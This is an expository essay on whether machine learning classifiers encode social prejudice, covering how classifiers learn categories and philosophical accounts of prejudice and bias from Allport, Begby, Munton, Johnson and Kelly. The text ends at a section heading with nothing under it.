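# Whether machine learning classifiers encode social prejudice in their learned categories

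## What does a classifier learn when it learns a category?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Classifiers are used to separate spam from ordinary email, flag X-rays that may show disease, and find abusive posts on social media. In machine learning, engineers collect examples that people have already sorted, rather than writing the sorting rule themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the program until it sorts the examples as those people did.

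Many classifiers sort people or their writing, and some treat social groups unequally. In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Johnson recounts an early case. In 1988, an inquiry found that a program for screening applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School had unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. Its programmers had modelled it on how the school's staff chose applicants.

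A classifier can treat groups unequally for many reasons. One possible cause is that it has learned a conceptual scheme (a set of categories, with certain features tied to each) based on a partial or unrepresentative view of some group. In people, such a scheme is one form of prejudice. Whether a classifier can have one depends first on what it learns when it learns a category.

### Skis and snowboards

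In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples. Johnson explains it with a program that must tell skis from snowboards. The programmer first chooses features, which are properties that a number can express, in this case length and width. In the training phase, the program stores the length, width and label ("ski" or "snowboard") of many objects, all supplied by a person. Each object becomes a point on a plane, with length along one axis and width along the other. Skis gather in one part of the plane because they are long and narrow, while snowboards, which are shorter and wider, gather in another.

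In the test phase, the program receives a new object's measurements without a label. Johnson uses k-nearest neighbours, which measures the straight-line distance from the new point to every stored point, takes the k closest, and outputs their most common label. Suppose the new object is 155 cm long and 25 cm wide. A stored snowboard of 158 by 26 cm is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, away. A stored ski of 170 by 8 cm is √(15² + 17²), or about 22.7, away. In Johnson's example k is 5, and the five nearest points are one ski and four snowboards, so the program outputs "snowboard".

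The code contains a formula for distance and an instruction to count labels, but no rule that short, wide objects are snowboards. Everything else comes from where the training examples lie. We can still recover something like a rule by running the procedure on every possible pair of length and width and colouring the plane according to the result. Two regions appear, and the line between them is called the decision boundary. The program's learned category "snowboard" is the region on one side of that line, which also includes any ironing board of suitable size.

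To find out how well the boundary works, programmers hold back some of the labelled examples during training and count the program's errors on them. A low count shows that the program agrees with the people who labelled the examples, on objects from the same source, but not that the labels were right.

### Neural networks

Length and width work for skis because a person picked them. A photograph reaches a computer as a long list of pixel values, and nobody can say in advance which combinations of pixels distinguish a dog from a wolf. A neural network computes its own features. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, divide such a network into two parts. A stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before, turns the input into a list of numbers, h. This list is the network's representation of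 the input. A final step then computes a score for every class c:

score(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

Here w(c) is a list of weights for the class, the same length as h. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and b(c) is a constant. The network outputs the label with the highest score. Training begins with more or less arbitrary weights. For each batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from favouring the correct labels, and the training procedure shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 or 350 passes through each dataset.

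Like the plane of skis and snowboards, the representation is a space with a point for every input, but it may have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Class c scores higher than class d wherever (w(c) − w(d)) · h + b(c) − b(d) is greater than zero. The points where this expression equals zero form a flat boundary, so a category in a network of this kind is a region with flat boundaries. The layers do the difficult part, which is to place photographs of dogs on one side of a boundary and photographs of wolves on the other.

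Papyan and colleagues trained three network designs on seven image datasets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training examples. The representations of each class drew together around their average, the class mean. The weights w(c) came to line up with the class means, and the network came close to choosing the class with the nearest mean. The squared distance from h to a class mean m is |h|² − 2 m · h + |m|². The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last if all the means lie equally far from the origin, so the nearest mean is then the one with the largest m · h. In a network that has reached this state, each category has an almost literal prototype, an average case against which the network compares new ones.

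Ordinary networks mostly do not reach this ideal arrangement. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that standard training can keep lowering the loss by making the numbers larger, without improving how the classes are arranged, and that unequal class sizes distort the arrangement further. They had to change the loss to come close to the ideal. But they too describe each class's weights as a learned prototype, and this description also fits ordinary networks, because the final step compares every input with one stored direction per class.

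### Classifying by prompt

A newer kind of classifier needs no labelled examples for its task. The user takes a language model already trained on a very large amount of text and, without changing its weights, gives it an instruction such as "Is the following post toxic or not toxic?", followed by the post. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) formally defines the output as the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the instruction and the text.

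Vision-language models do something similar with pictures. They have one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce points in the same space. As *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) describes the method, the user inserts each class name into a template, "a photo of a {class name}", and the program picks the class whose text lies at the smallest angle to the image. Averaging over several templates usually helps. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the user supplies the descriptions, so anyone can create a category by typing its name.

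In a prompted classifier, the category's name helps determine its boundary, through whatever associations the word had in the text or captions the company used to train the model. The name has no such effect in the ski program, where replacing "ski" with "class 0" throughout would leave the boundary unchanged.

The two routes can lead to different categories with the same name. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the prediction methods of 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that answers a typed question about a text with a probability for each option. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. On 18 of the other 34, they attributed the shortfall mainly to a convention that the annotators (the people who label the examples) followed but the label's name leaves out. Assigning these causes is partly a matter of judgement.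 In a dataset of implicit hate speech, for instance, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev followed the label's plain meaning and applied it to 85 test posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. When the researchers wrote the missing conventions into the questions, scores rose by 2.5 points, much less than the 14.4 points that fully rewritten questions added.

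Both kinds of classifier are in use, and which is more accurate depends largely on the number of labelled examples. According to the review of earlier work in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026), a trained classifier needs about 100 examples on average to match the other kind, though on tasks with only two labels it can need thousands to do better.

### Label, learned category and social category

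Consider an image classifier that has "White" among its labels. The word can refer to three different things.

The *label* is the name that somebody attached to certain training photographs. Inside the network it is only a position in a list.

The *learned category* is the set of photographs that the trained network assigns to that label, together with the features it uses to do so. Those features might include skin tone, but also hair, lighting or the background.

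The *social category* is a group of people that a society recognises. It has a history, it may have a legal definition, and people dispute who belongs to it. It existed before the dataset, and retraining the network does not change it.

A sentence like "the classifier recognises White people" conflates the learned category with the social category. If a woman sits for two photographs, one in bright light and one in shadow, the network may put the first in the learned category and leave out the second, even though she belongs to the same social category in both.

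Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, treats social categories as constructs, the social scientist's term for things that can't be observed directly, such as creditworthiness or the toxicity of language. Whoever builds a system has to choose something observable to stand for the construct, a step called operationalisation. A form that offers exactly two genders is one such choice. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) adds that every such choice involves assumptions, so the construct and its stand-in may not match.

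A classifier can reproduce its labels perfectly without learning the quality they are meant to record. For example, imagine a firm that wants software to identify good employees. It has records on 400 people and labels the 200 whom managers promoted "good". The features are each person's sales and how many evenings a week they stay late. Suppose the managers, perhaps without noticing, promoted everyone who stayed late at least twice a week and nobody else. A model trained on these records places its boundary at two evenings and matches all 400 labels. It also matches the labels on held-back cases, because the same managers produced them. The model has learned which people these managers promote. It therefore classifies the firm's best salesperson, who leaves at five to collect her children, as "not good", and this matches her label in the firm's records.

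Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, described the same difficulty to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. An employer has to define "good" as a specific, measurable property before a computer can search for it. Reasonable people will disagree about which property to use, but the computer treats its training examples as correct. In Jacobs's example, the employer measures quality by average salary over the last three years, so the system treats any existing pay gap between men and women as a gap in quality.

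Something close to the invented case has happened with RVL-CDIP, a standard dataset for testing software that sorts scanned documents. It holds 400,000 pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) checked all the labels against category definitions, which the original release lacked, and found about 10.5% of them wrong. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Yet the best reported accuracy on the dataset is 98.8%, which a model can hardly reach without reproducing most of the wrong labels. Larson and Leach also found that 92% of the pages carry identification codes from the litigation. A classifier given only features of these codes chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Removing the codes lowered a leading model's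 accuracy by 11 percentage points. Part of what such models had learned under "letter" was therefore how the archive stamped its pages. No social group is involved, which makes this a clean example of how a classifier can match the labels with high accuracy and still learn a category that differs a good deal from the one the word names.

### Two technical meanings of "bias"

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat each label as a measurement, made up of the true answer plus an error, and split the error into parts. One part comes from the item, which may be blurred or ambiguous. Another comes from the annotator's stable tendencies, such as a lack of medical knowledge or a strong political leaning. A third comes from passing circumstances such as tiredness. (For subjective tasks like spotting hate speech, they allow that the true answer may differ from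 one annotator to the next.) Errors from tiredness tend to cancel out if enough people label the same item. But a tendency that all the annotators share, such as the managers' fondness for late evenings, does not cancel out, and training builds it into the learned category.

In statistics, "bias" is the difference between the average of many estimates and the true value. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too heavy is biased, while one whose errors average out to zero is only imprecise. The term implies no moral judgment, and it makes sense only relative to a chosen target. The promotion model is unbiased as an estimate of who gets promoted but may be heavily biased as an estimate of who works well.

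*Inductive bias* is another sense of bias: the assumption a learning procedure needs to choose among the many boundaries that fit any finite set of examples. The nearest-neighbour procedure assumes that objects close together share a label. It also gives every feature equal weight, unit for unit, so if the programmer switches width from centimetres to millimetres but leaves length in centimetres, differences in width count ten times as much and some objects may change category. Johnson gives the example of a robot that uses flat images to find its way around solid objects. Any flat image fits many arrangements of objects, so the robot needs assumptions, such as that light comes from above, which is usually correct. Johnson concludes that bias exists wherever induction does, and argues for a neutral sense of the word that covers reliable and harmless biases as well as objectionable ones.

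Social prejudice is narrower than inductive or statistical bias. Philosophers give competing accounts of it, but it concerns how people are treated based on a picture of their social group. The ski program has an inductive bias, and it would have a statistical bias if the tape measure were badly marked, but neither would be a social prejudice because the program doesn't deal with groups of people. The promotion model does. If the employees who leave at five are mostly mothers, its category "good employee" works against a social group, even though its features include neither the word "mother" nor any record of sex.

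## What would make a category prejudiced?

Even if nobody at the firm in the promotion example dislikes mothers or believes anything false about them, the model's category "good employee" may still be prejudiced. That depends on what prejudice is, and the people who study it disagree. Some say it lies in bad reasoning, others in negative stereotypes, skewed attention or distorted perception. Nearly all of them were writing about people, so their accounts need some adapting to apply to a category such as "nurse", which, unlike a belief, is not by itself something that can be false or unjustified.

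### Judgement without warrant

The psychologist Gordon Allport gave the classic account of prejudice in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). According to Vinten's *On Prejudice* (2025), Allport understood prejudice as thinking ill of others without sufficient warrant, based on an unwarranted idea about their whole group. One of his opening examples is a white truck driver in Rhodesia who passes some idle African men and mutters that they are lazy. A few hours later he sees African men heaving two-hundred-pound sacks of grain, singing as they work, and grumbles that they are savages. Seeing them work should have made him question his first judgement, but he just finds another insult.

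For Allport, a mistaken prejudgement becomes a prejudice only if the person does not reverse it when given new knowledge. Hostility alone is not enough: most Americans were hostile to Nazi leaders during the Second World War, but Allport did not count that as prejudice because there was abundant evidence of what the party did.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker makes the same distinction using the example of Solomon, a boy in an isolated farming community who believes that women are not half as competent as men at abstract thinking. He has never met a woman who pursued it, the local library's only books on such subjects are by men, and the men he knows agree with one another. Fricker regards his belief as an honest mistake. Then Solomon goes to university and studies alongside women who are good at abstract thinking. If he still holds his belief after that, she calls it a prejudice.

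This account applies to categories only indirectly. Anyone who strongly associates "female" with "nurse" will tend to reason as if nurses were women, and may have good or bad grounds for that generalisation. So we might call a category prejudiced when it leads people to make unfavourable generalisations without good grounds. The test of new knowledge is harder to apply to a category, because it concerns how a person handles evidence over time, and a category is only one result of that process.

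### A negative stereotype, however acquired

In *Prejudice* (2021), the philosopher Endre Begby defines prejudice as a "negatively charged stereotype" that targets a group and, through the group, its members. He denies that it has to involve any failure of reasoning. McKenna, in a review of the book, describes this approach as non-ideal epistemology, which asks what people are justified in believing given limited minds and imperfect information. People have to rely on short cuts, and some also live in a bad information environment, where the available evidence is misleading.

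Begby's example is Jonny, who sees that most of the pupils in his maths class are boys, often hears from teachers that boys are better at maths, and concludes that they are. Begby argues that this belief can be justified on the evidence Jonny has, even if we wish he had better evidence. In *Prejudiced Belief*, Begby compares such beliefs with abandoned scientific theories. Most of those theories turned out to be false, but that does not settle whether scientists of the time were justified in holding them. He also distinguishes blame from liability, arguing that a justified believer isn't to blame for the harm that follows but may still owe something to the people harmed.

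McKenna objects that all this assumes a theory of justification on which only the evidence available to the believer matters. If a society has forgotten a genocide in its past, its members' beliefs about their history may fit everything they have read and heard. Yet something is wrong with those beliefs, and with people whose situation leaves most of their beliefs on the subject false.

Vinten thinks the definition covers cases it shouldn't. Someone who thinks badly of a man because he belongs to a neo-Nazi party is applying a negative generalisation about a group to one of its members. So is a doctor who knows that the people she treats typically die young, an example Vinten takes from the philosopher Jessie Munton. Few of us would call either of them prejudiced.

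Begby's account is the easiest to apply to categories because it depends on a stereotype's content, not on how anyone acquired it. A category that ties "bad at maths" to "girl" counts as prejudiced. However, the account covers only negative stereotypes, which is a drawback. "Nurses are women" isn't insulting, but a category built on it can still lead to errors about men who are nurses.

### Prejudice without a false belief

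Munton (2021) moves further from the classic view, arguing in *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience* that a person can be prejudiced even when all her information is accurate and well founded. The fault can lie entirely in which information comes to mind most easily. Munton calls the pattern of how easily different information comes to mind a salience structure, and holds that someone is prejudiced against a group when her salience structure is unduly organised around that category.

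The notes to the podcast episode *Why Knowledge is Not Enough* illustrate salience with a supermarket aisle, where what stands out to a shopper depends both on how the staff arranged the products and on what she likes to eat. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* gives two examples closer to prejudice. Esther is an unexceptional child whose loving parents know her good and bad points but bring up the good ones when they talk about her. Mary has many kinds of beliefs about Muslims, all of them accurate, so there are none to correct, yet the word "Muslim" brings terrorist attacks to her mind before anything else.

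Everybody's attention favours something, so the account has to explain what makes an ordering undue. Munton's answer is epistemic, concerning how well people come to know things. Hear This Idea connects it with cognitive flexibility, the ability to form true beliefs reliably across many contexts. If thoughts of attacks crowd out everything else Mary knows, she will struggle to understand a Muslim neighbour's views on the local school. Particular cases remain open to dispute, since a counter-terrorism officer might have good reason to prioritise the same facts at work.

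Munton's account applies more to whole schemes of categories than to single categories. On this account, each category can be correct on its own, and the fault lies in how much importance the scheme gives to one of them.

### Seeing a gun that is not there

*Putting Racism Back in the Head* (Scott, 2025) defends a version of the older view that personal racism is a kind of cognitive defect. Most philosophers had given up that view for moral or political accounts. Scott defines a racist attitude as a partly cognitive attitude about racial groups that distorts a person's other thoughts, feelings or perceptions about those groups. Such an attitude need not be hostile or irrational.

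Scott (2026), in *Racist perception*, considers a police officer who sees a gun in the hand of a Black suspect who is holding a phone. Whether the perception is racist doesn't depend on its content. An officer traumatised by a shooting, who sees guns in everybody's hands, might have exactly the same experience, as might someone looking at a projected illusion, and neither perception would be racist. The first officer's perception is racist if a racist attitude distorted it in the right way, even if the suspect really did have a gun by chance. A single error therefore proves little, but Scott argues that we can reasonably take a significant tendency to make such errors about one race as a sign of racism.

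The argument against rival theories depends on that claim. Some philosophers hold that racist attitudes must be irrational, and others that they must be immoral. Many attitudes that are neither can distort what a person sees, since a merely false belief is enough. If either theory were right, a tendency to see guns in Black people's hands would therefore be weak evidence of racism, and people who treat it as strong evidence would be unreasonable. Scott would rather reject these theories than accept that conclusion. Anyone who thinks people are too quick to infer racism from such tendencies can resist the argument at this step.

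Scott leaves open the case of a visual system that becomes better tuned to some racial groups just because it has seen more of them, without any attitude. This case matters for categories learned from examples. *Perceptual Skill And Social Structure* (Munton, 2019) examines a related case, in which unjust social structures "gerrymander" the regularities from which the visual system infers what is out there. The resulting beliefs can meet the usual standards of justification, so Munton places the flaw in the society that supplied the sample rather than in the individual.

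### Prototypes

To apply this to a category, we need to know what a category contains besides a definition. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir (2024) use prototypes in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*. Psychologists have found that people reliably rate some members of a category as more typical than others, such as robins over penguins among birds. People also learn the typical members earlier, sort them faster, and mention them more readily when asked for examples. Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that the prototype determines what belongs to the category. For example, everyone may agree that a male nurse is a nurse and still picture a woman when they think of a nurse.

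On one account, a prototype is a set of weighted features. The prototype for "apple" might weight colour as 70% red, 25% green and 5% yellow, and the prototype for "nurse" gives "woman" a heavy weight. Each weight supports a generalisation, such as "nurses are women", which people then apply to individuals, as when a patient takes a male nurse for a doctor.

Language models are relevant because they produce weights of the same form. A model learns by predicting words hidden from it during training, so for the text "Apples are the colour …" it gives a probability to every word that might follow. Rudolph and colleagues argue that if those probabilities match how people write, they are evidence about the writers' prototypes. An early model, GPT-2, continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute". This suggests that the training text linked women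 with prostitution more strongly than it did men, not that anybody thinks of the typical woman as a prostitute.

People may not write online as they talk or think. Rudolph and colleagues reply that a radical difference is unlikely, because language models show many of the same biases as human subjects in experiments. Even so, text is an imperfect guide to people's concepts. Writers seldom mention what they take for granted, and they may mention a green apple because it is unusual. The method also needs a model with little training beyond the original text, since companies now train their models further to avoid stereotypes, and the models' answers then reveal less about the people who wrote that text.

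Rudolph and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a generalisation can be biased. First, it may be false. About 85% of American nurses are women, so a model that links "nurse" to female pronouns 95% of the time overstates the proportion. Second, it may be true but fragile, meaning that it would stop being true if circumstances changed. The 85% figure is fragile if it results from social pressures on who goes into nursing. Third, it may be true and robust but still unfair to use. In their example, Bob leaves Jan out of a basketball team because women are on average shorter than men, without checking how tall Jan is or how well she plays. Inaccurate generalisations are the clearer case of prejudice, since it is disputed whether accurate ones can make a category prejudiced.

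The same paper proposes conceptual engineering as a remedy. This is the deliberate revision of concepts, as when astronomers changed "planet" so that it no longer covered Pluto. It involves finding out what a concept is now, deciding what it ought to be, and getting people to adopt the new version. Most philosophers in the field have worked on definitions, but Rudolph and colleagues want to revise prototypes too. For instance, campaigners extended the definition of "rape" to cover rape within marriage, but anyone who still pictures a stranger in an alley has the wrong prototype, because the attacker is more often someone the victim knows.

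On this view, debiasing a language model is a tool of conceptual engineering. In one common method, people rank a model's answers by written rules, one of which forbids stereotypes. A second model learns to imitate the rankings, and the first then learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Whoever writes the rules has to decide what "nurse" should bring to mind. Rudolph and colleagues worry that this gives the few institutions able to train such models a good deal of influence over everyone's concepts.

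Neufeld's *Engineering Social Concepts* (2024) raises a difficulty for projects of this kind. According to the leading psychological theories, the parts of a concept that give rise to stereotypes follow the statistics of a person's surroundings, so people will keep picturing nurses as women as long as most of the nurses they meet are women, whatever a chatbot writes. Rudolph and colleagues answer that chatbots are becoming a large part of those surroundings, and that better portrayals in the media are known to affect how people think. They predict that chatbots will have a similar effect.

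### Four faults of a conceptual scheme

A conceptual scheme's picture of a social group consists of the categories available for the group's members, the features tied to those categories with their weights, and the order in which those features come into play. The picture is *partial* if it derives from only some of the group's members, or suits only some of them, but the scheme applies it to all. It is *unrepresentative* if its weights or the order of its features differ systematically from what a fair survey of the group would support in the population on which the scheme will be used. Both terms are relative to that population, so a scheme that serves well in one town may be unrepresentative in the next.

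A category can become prejudiced through an *unrepresentative sample*. For example, a school might want software that detects which pupils are paying attention from how many seconds per minute they look at the teacher. When they are listening, half the pupils look for 50 seconds. The other half, who grew up in families where staring at an adult is rude, look for 28. Pupils who are not listening look for 15, whatever their background. The program stores an average for "attentive" and another for "inattentive", and assigns each pupil to the nearer one. If the engineers film only the first half of the pupils, the averages are 50 and 15 and the boundary is midway between them, at 32.5. The program then classifies every listening pupil from the second half as inattentive. If the engineers film everyone, the "attentive" average falls to 39 and the boundary to 27, and the program classifies all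 the pupils correctly.

A scheme may also be *too coarse* for some groups. In another school, only one pupil in ten comes from a family of the second kind. The engineers film everyone, so their sample is sound. The average for "attentive" is now 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 28, or 47.8, and the boundary is at 31.4. The program again gets the minority wrong, and more filming in the same proportions won't help. The engineers would need to add a second prototype for "attentive" or use a different feature. According to Hear This Idea, the US air force had a similar problem in the late 1940s, when it designed cockpits around the average measurements of its pilots and they fitted almost every actual pilot badly.

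A category can also have a *prototype loaded with a stereotype*. Suppose boys cause 60% of the disruption in a school's records, but the staff picture a disruptive pupil as a boy nine times out of ten. Even if they have seen a fair sample of incidents, they can pick up the stereotype from films, staffroom talk or the way earlier teachers wrote their reports. It shows when a teacher hears a noise behind her and has to guess who made it.

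Munton adds *skewed salience*. Suppose a teacher knows that pupils from a Traveller family miss some weeks in spring, read well and look after the younger children. These beliefs are all true, and she gives each fact its proper weight when she thinks carefully. But the absences come to mind first whenever she hears the family's name, even when she is choosing parts for the school play.

The faults can occur together, and one can cause another, as when a poor sample leads to a loaded prototype. Distinguishing them is useful because they need different repairs. Erin Beeghly similarly argues in *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* that the wrongs of stereotyping are many and diverse, and Puddifoot (2026), reviewing the book, finds this pluralism compelling.

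In this report, a category is prejudiced when its treatment of a social group rests on a stereotype or on a partial or unrepresentative picture of that group, meaning that the group would fare differently if the fault were fixed. The same faults in a category about skis are not prejudice. The promotion model meets this definition because the employees its managers had labelled "good" were an unrepresentative sample of the good employees. With a fair sample, the model would count the salesperson who leaves at five as a good employee.

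### Three hard cases

A man who admires nurses has always pictured them as women, so in hospital he asks a male nurse when the nurse is coming. Allport's account does not cover him because he thinks ill of nobody, and Begby's definition does not because his stereotype of nurses is not negative. The working notion counts his category as prejudiced because a loaded prototype leads him to misclassify men who do this job. That seems right, as long as calling the category prejudiced does not imply malice. One patient's mistake does little harm, but hospital software that repeats it all day does more.

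A landlord, by contrast, may know that Roma tenants pay their rent as reliably as anyone else but turn them away because he dislikes them. He is prejudiced in the ordinary sense, but his category "reliable tenant" is not. A colleague who did not share his dislike could use his records and categories to let the flats fairly. (Taken strictly, Scott's definition would not count his dislike as racist if it distorted none of his thoughts, feelings or perceptions, which is a weakness of the definition.) But if the landlord's past decisions became the labels for a program that screens applicants, the program would learn a category of acceptable tenants that excludes Roma families. His dislike would then have produced a faulty category, which the program would apply even if its next user did not share the dislike.

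In a final example, a four-year-old girl has only heard people speak the way they do in her village. When a man with a foreign accent comes to the door, she tells her mother that he can't talk properly. Her category of proper talking comes from an unrepresentative sample, and it makes her treat people with foreign accents as deficient. The category is therefore prejudiced by the working notion, though most people would hesitate to call the girl prejudiced.

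### Is this only ignorance?

Her case supports a serious objection. The people each of us knows are a skewed sample of humanity, so everyone must have many categories with one of the four faults. If one such fault is enough to make a category prejudiced, the word "prejudice" no longer distinguishes the truck driver from the child, and we might as well say "ignorance" instead.

Ignorance alone does not make a category prejudiced. A girl who had never heard a foreign accent and asked, "Why does he talk like that?" would be ignorant without being prejudiced. Prejudice arises when a narrow picture is treated as complete and someone gets worse treatment as a result.

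Allport, Fricker and Vinten would add a further condition, resistance to new evidence. The girl will probably revise her idea of proper talking within a week of starting school, and if so she was never prejudiced. Vinten defends this standard view against Begby, who thinks that Solomon might reasonably keep his belief even at university. Begby's argument relies on stereotypes usually being generics, loose generalisations such as "ducks lay eggs", which we go on accepting although many ducks lay none. A single counterexample would refute "All women are bad at abstract thinking", but a few brilliant women need not refute the generic version. Begby also describes evidential preemption, in which someone passes on a belief and warns that others will deny it and should not be trusted. If Solomon had good reason to trust the speaker about the belief, he had some reason to heed the warning too.

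To see how much evidence Solomon would need to give up his belief, suppose he gives odds of 19 to 1 that only one woman in five is good at abstract thinking, rather than one in two. Meeting a capable woman at random is 2.5 times as likely if the share is one in two (0.5 divided by 0.2), so he should divide his odds by 2.5 each time. After four such women in a row, his odds drop below even. University students are selected for ability, so each capable student should move him less. This helps Begby explain why Solomon might be slow to change his mind, but Begby grants that after some finite number of such meetings the belief would no longer be rational.

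Vinten also draws on the philosopher M. Giulia Napolitano, who distinguishes two kinds of generic statement. "American barns are red" is true because many of them are. "Sea turtles are long-lived" is true because of something in the nature of sea turtles, although many die young. Napolitano argues that a prejudice is a generic of the second kind, because it attributes the bad trait to the group's nature. Solomon's belief would then have to be tested against more evidence than the number of clever women. At university he will also learn that many academic disciplines long excluded women, which explains why his library has few books by women without any appeal to their nature. Napolitano concedes that this does not prove that prejudice can never be rational. Vinten admits that the standard view still needs an account of which new knowledge should count.

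A category can show something like resistance, too. If a patient mistakes every male nurse he meets for a doctor, he never counts those men as nurses, so meeting them doesn't correct his belief that nurses are women. A category that causes its own counterexamples to be misclassified is worse than one that the next few cases will correct.

Even so, resistance is better treated as a condition for calling a person prejudiced than for calling a category prejudiced. Solomon's category of abstract thinkers is the same on his last day at home as on his first day at university, and a woman who asked him for a place in a study group would get the same answer on either day. Resistance matters for what we should think of Solomon and for how hard it will be to change his mind. If we separate the two uses, calling a category "prejudiced" doesn't accuse anyone, which readers used to the everyday word will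 have to keep in mind.

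## Can a system without attitudes hold a prejudice?

Some people will object to calling a machine prejudiced, even if calling a category prejudiced accuses nobody. Solomon and the truck driver had attitudes towards women and African men, but a nearest-neighbour program stores numbers, measures the distances between them and has no view of anyone. Johnson argues that such a program can still be biased against a social group in much the same sense as a person, because a bias is defined by its role in getting from evidence to a conclusion.

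### Bias defined by its function

Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, describes Mary, who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics and is rejected by all of them. One evaluator, Mr T, has written books arguing that women are naturally worse than men at abstract thinking. Another, Ms O, sincerely believes in equality but finds that Mary somehow seems less suitable, for reasons Ms O could not defend if questioned. The third programme uses MatGPT, software trained on data about which past students went on to successful careers. Most of those successful students were men.

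A theory that equates bias with a belief about women fits Mr T and has trouble with the other two. Johnson's functional account is meant to cover all three. Johnson (2024), in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, sets out its parts, which fit together as an argument:

1. Evidence alone never settles what to conclude about a case nobody has observed yet, because many conclusions fit it. Philosophers call this underdetermination.
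2. Anything that reaches a conclusion anyway must contain something that steers it systematically towards some of those conclusions and away from others. Whatever does the steering is a bias.
3. A bias is social if it starts from a person's membership of a social category and ends with a trait that is stereotypical of that category.
4. These definitions do not mention what a bias is made of. A conscious belief, an automatic association and a learning algorithm can all do the same job, much as gears and quartz crystals can both keep time.

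It follows that MatGPT has a social bias if it moves from "woman" to "unsuited to mathematics", whatever goes on in between.

The first two premises come from the study of vision, where they are fairly uncontroversial. People see depth in a shaded picture because their visual system, like Johnson's robot, assumes light comes from above. Johnson points out that a deep-sea creature, used to light from cracks in the sea floor, would see bumps where we see hollows. People don't discover this assumption by looking inward, and it works well wherever the sun is the main source of light, so on this account a bias need not be conscious or bad.

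### Good and bad with computers

The fourth premise is harder to accept because it implies that a system can act on a stereotype it does not contain in any form. Johnson's example is a nearest-neighbour program that uses only people's age to classify them as good or bad with computers.

Suppose a programmer trains a k-nearest-neighbours classifier on the ages of twenty people. The ten labelled "good" are 18, 21, 25, 29, 33, 38, 44, 50, 63 and 72 years old. The ten labelled "bad" are 35, 56, 60, 66, 68, 71, 75, 79, 82 and 86. The program then classifies Jan, who is 70. With k set to 5, it uses the labels of the five people closest to her in age, who are 71, 68, 72, 66 and 75. Four of the five are labelled "bad", so the program outputs "bad".

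If we try every age in turn, we find that the program classifies everyone under 55 as good with computers and everyone over 55 as bad. A person of 54 has neighbours aged 44, 50, 56, 60 and 63, three of whom are "good". For a person of 56, the 66-year-old replaces the 44-year-old, and the majority becomes "bad". The program would even misclassify the 72-year-old in its own training data, because the labels of the people aged 66, 68, 71 and 75 outvote hers.

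The program behaves exactly as if it followed the rule "people over 55 are bad with computers". But, as in the ski program, the code contains no such rule, and the number 55 appears in neither the code nor the data. Johnson calls this kind of bias *truly implicit*. Similarly, a chess player who thinks about each move as it comes may be surprised when her opponent complains that she always brings her queen out early.

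Johnson thinks people can have truly implicit biases too. Two colleagues might each step in to help Jan join a video call. One explains that Jan is elderly and that elderly people are bad with computers. The other can't say why she helped, and sincerely says that elderly people are as good with computers as anyone else. She may unconsciously believe otherwise. Or she may just be comparing Jan with people she has met, as the program does, without holding any such belief.

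Removing a bias of this kind means changing the examples, the features or the method, since there is no rule to delete. Knowing where the examples came from also helps. In one of Johnson's scenarios, the programmer collected them at a library on the afternoon when teenagers were teaching care home residents to use social media, so the sample has too many skilled young people and too many struggling old ones. In another, whoever labelled the examples was prejudiced and marked capable older people as "bad". Either would make the category prejudiced by the working notion, because it would rest on an unrepresentative picture of older people. Johnson also considers a careful sample from a society in which older people really do struggle more, and it is much less clear whether the category would be prejudiced in that case.

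### Departure from a norm

The main rival account comes from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who defines bias in his book *Bias* (2022) as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A referee who favours one team departs from the norm of impartiality, and a biased coin departs from the standard set by fair coins. Nobody blames the coin, so Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a non-pejorative sense.

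Defining bias as a systematic departure from a standard seems to cover too much. Johnson mentions someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle", which fits the definition but is hardly a bias. A review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of a basketball referee who has misunderstood one rule and penalises the wrong player every time, regardless of team. The referee is incompetent, but most people would not call him biased. Kelly replies that he wants to capture the theoretically important notion, which may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

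He also suggests that the clearer cases of bias break a symmetry, a requirement to treat like cases alike. The partial referee breaks it by treating the two teams differently, which the merely bad referee doesn't do. The likeness has to be relevant, so a team that hires better players over worse ones isn't biased.

Kelly and Johnson disagree about how much of bias underdetermination can explain. In *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly argues that many paradigm cases of bias do not involve it. Suppose Mary's file contains outstanding results in every mathematics course she has taken, and Ms O rejects her anyway. The evidence left little or no room for doubt, and Ms O disregarded it. Johnson anticipates this objection and suggests that such a bias may have developed from capacities for filling gaps in evidence, even if it now operates where there is no gap. That is possible, but Johnson's account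 then depends on a history that may be hard to establish. Kelly explains the case more simply, as a departure from the norm of believing what the evidence supports.

### One classifier, several biases

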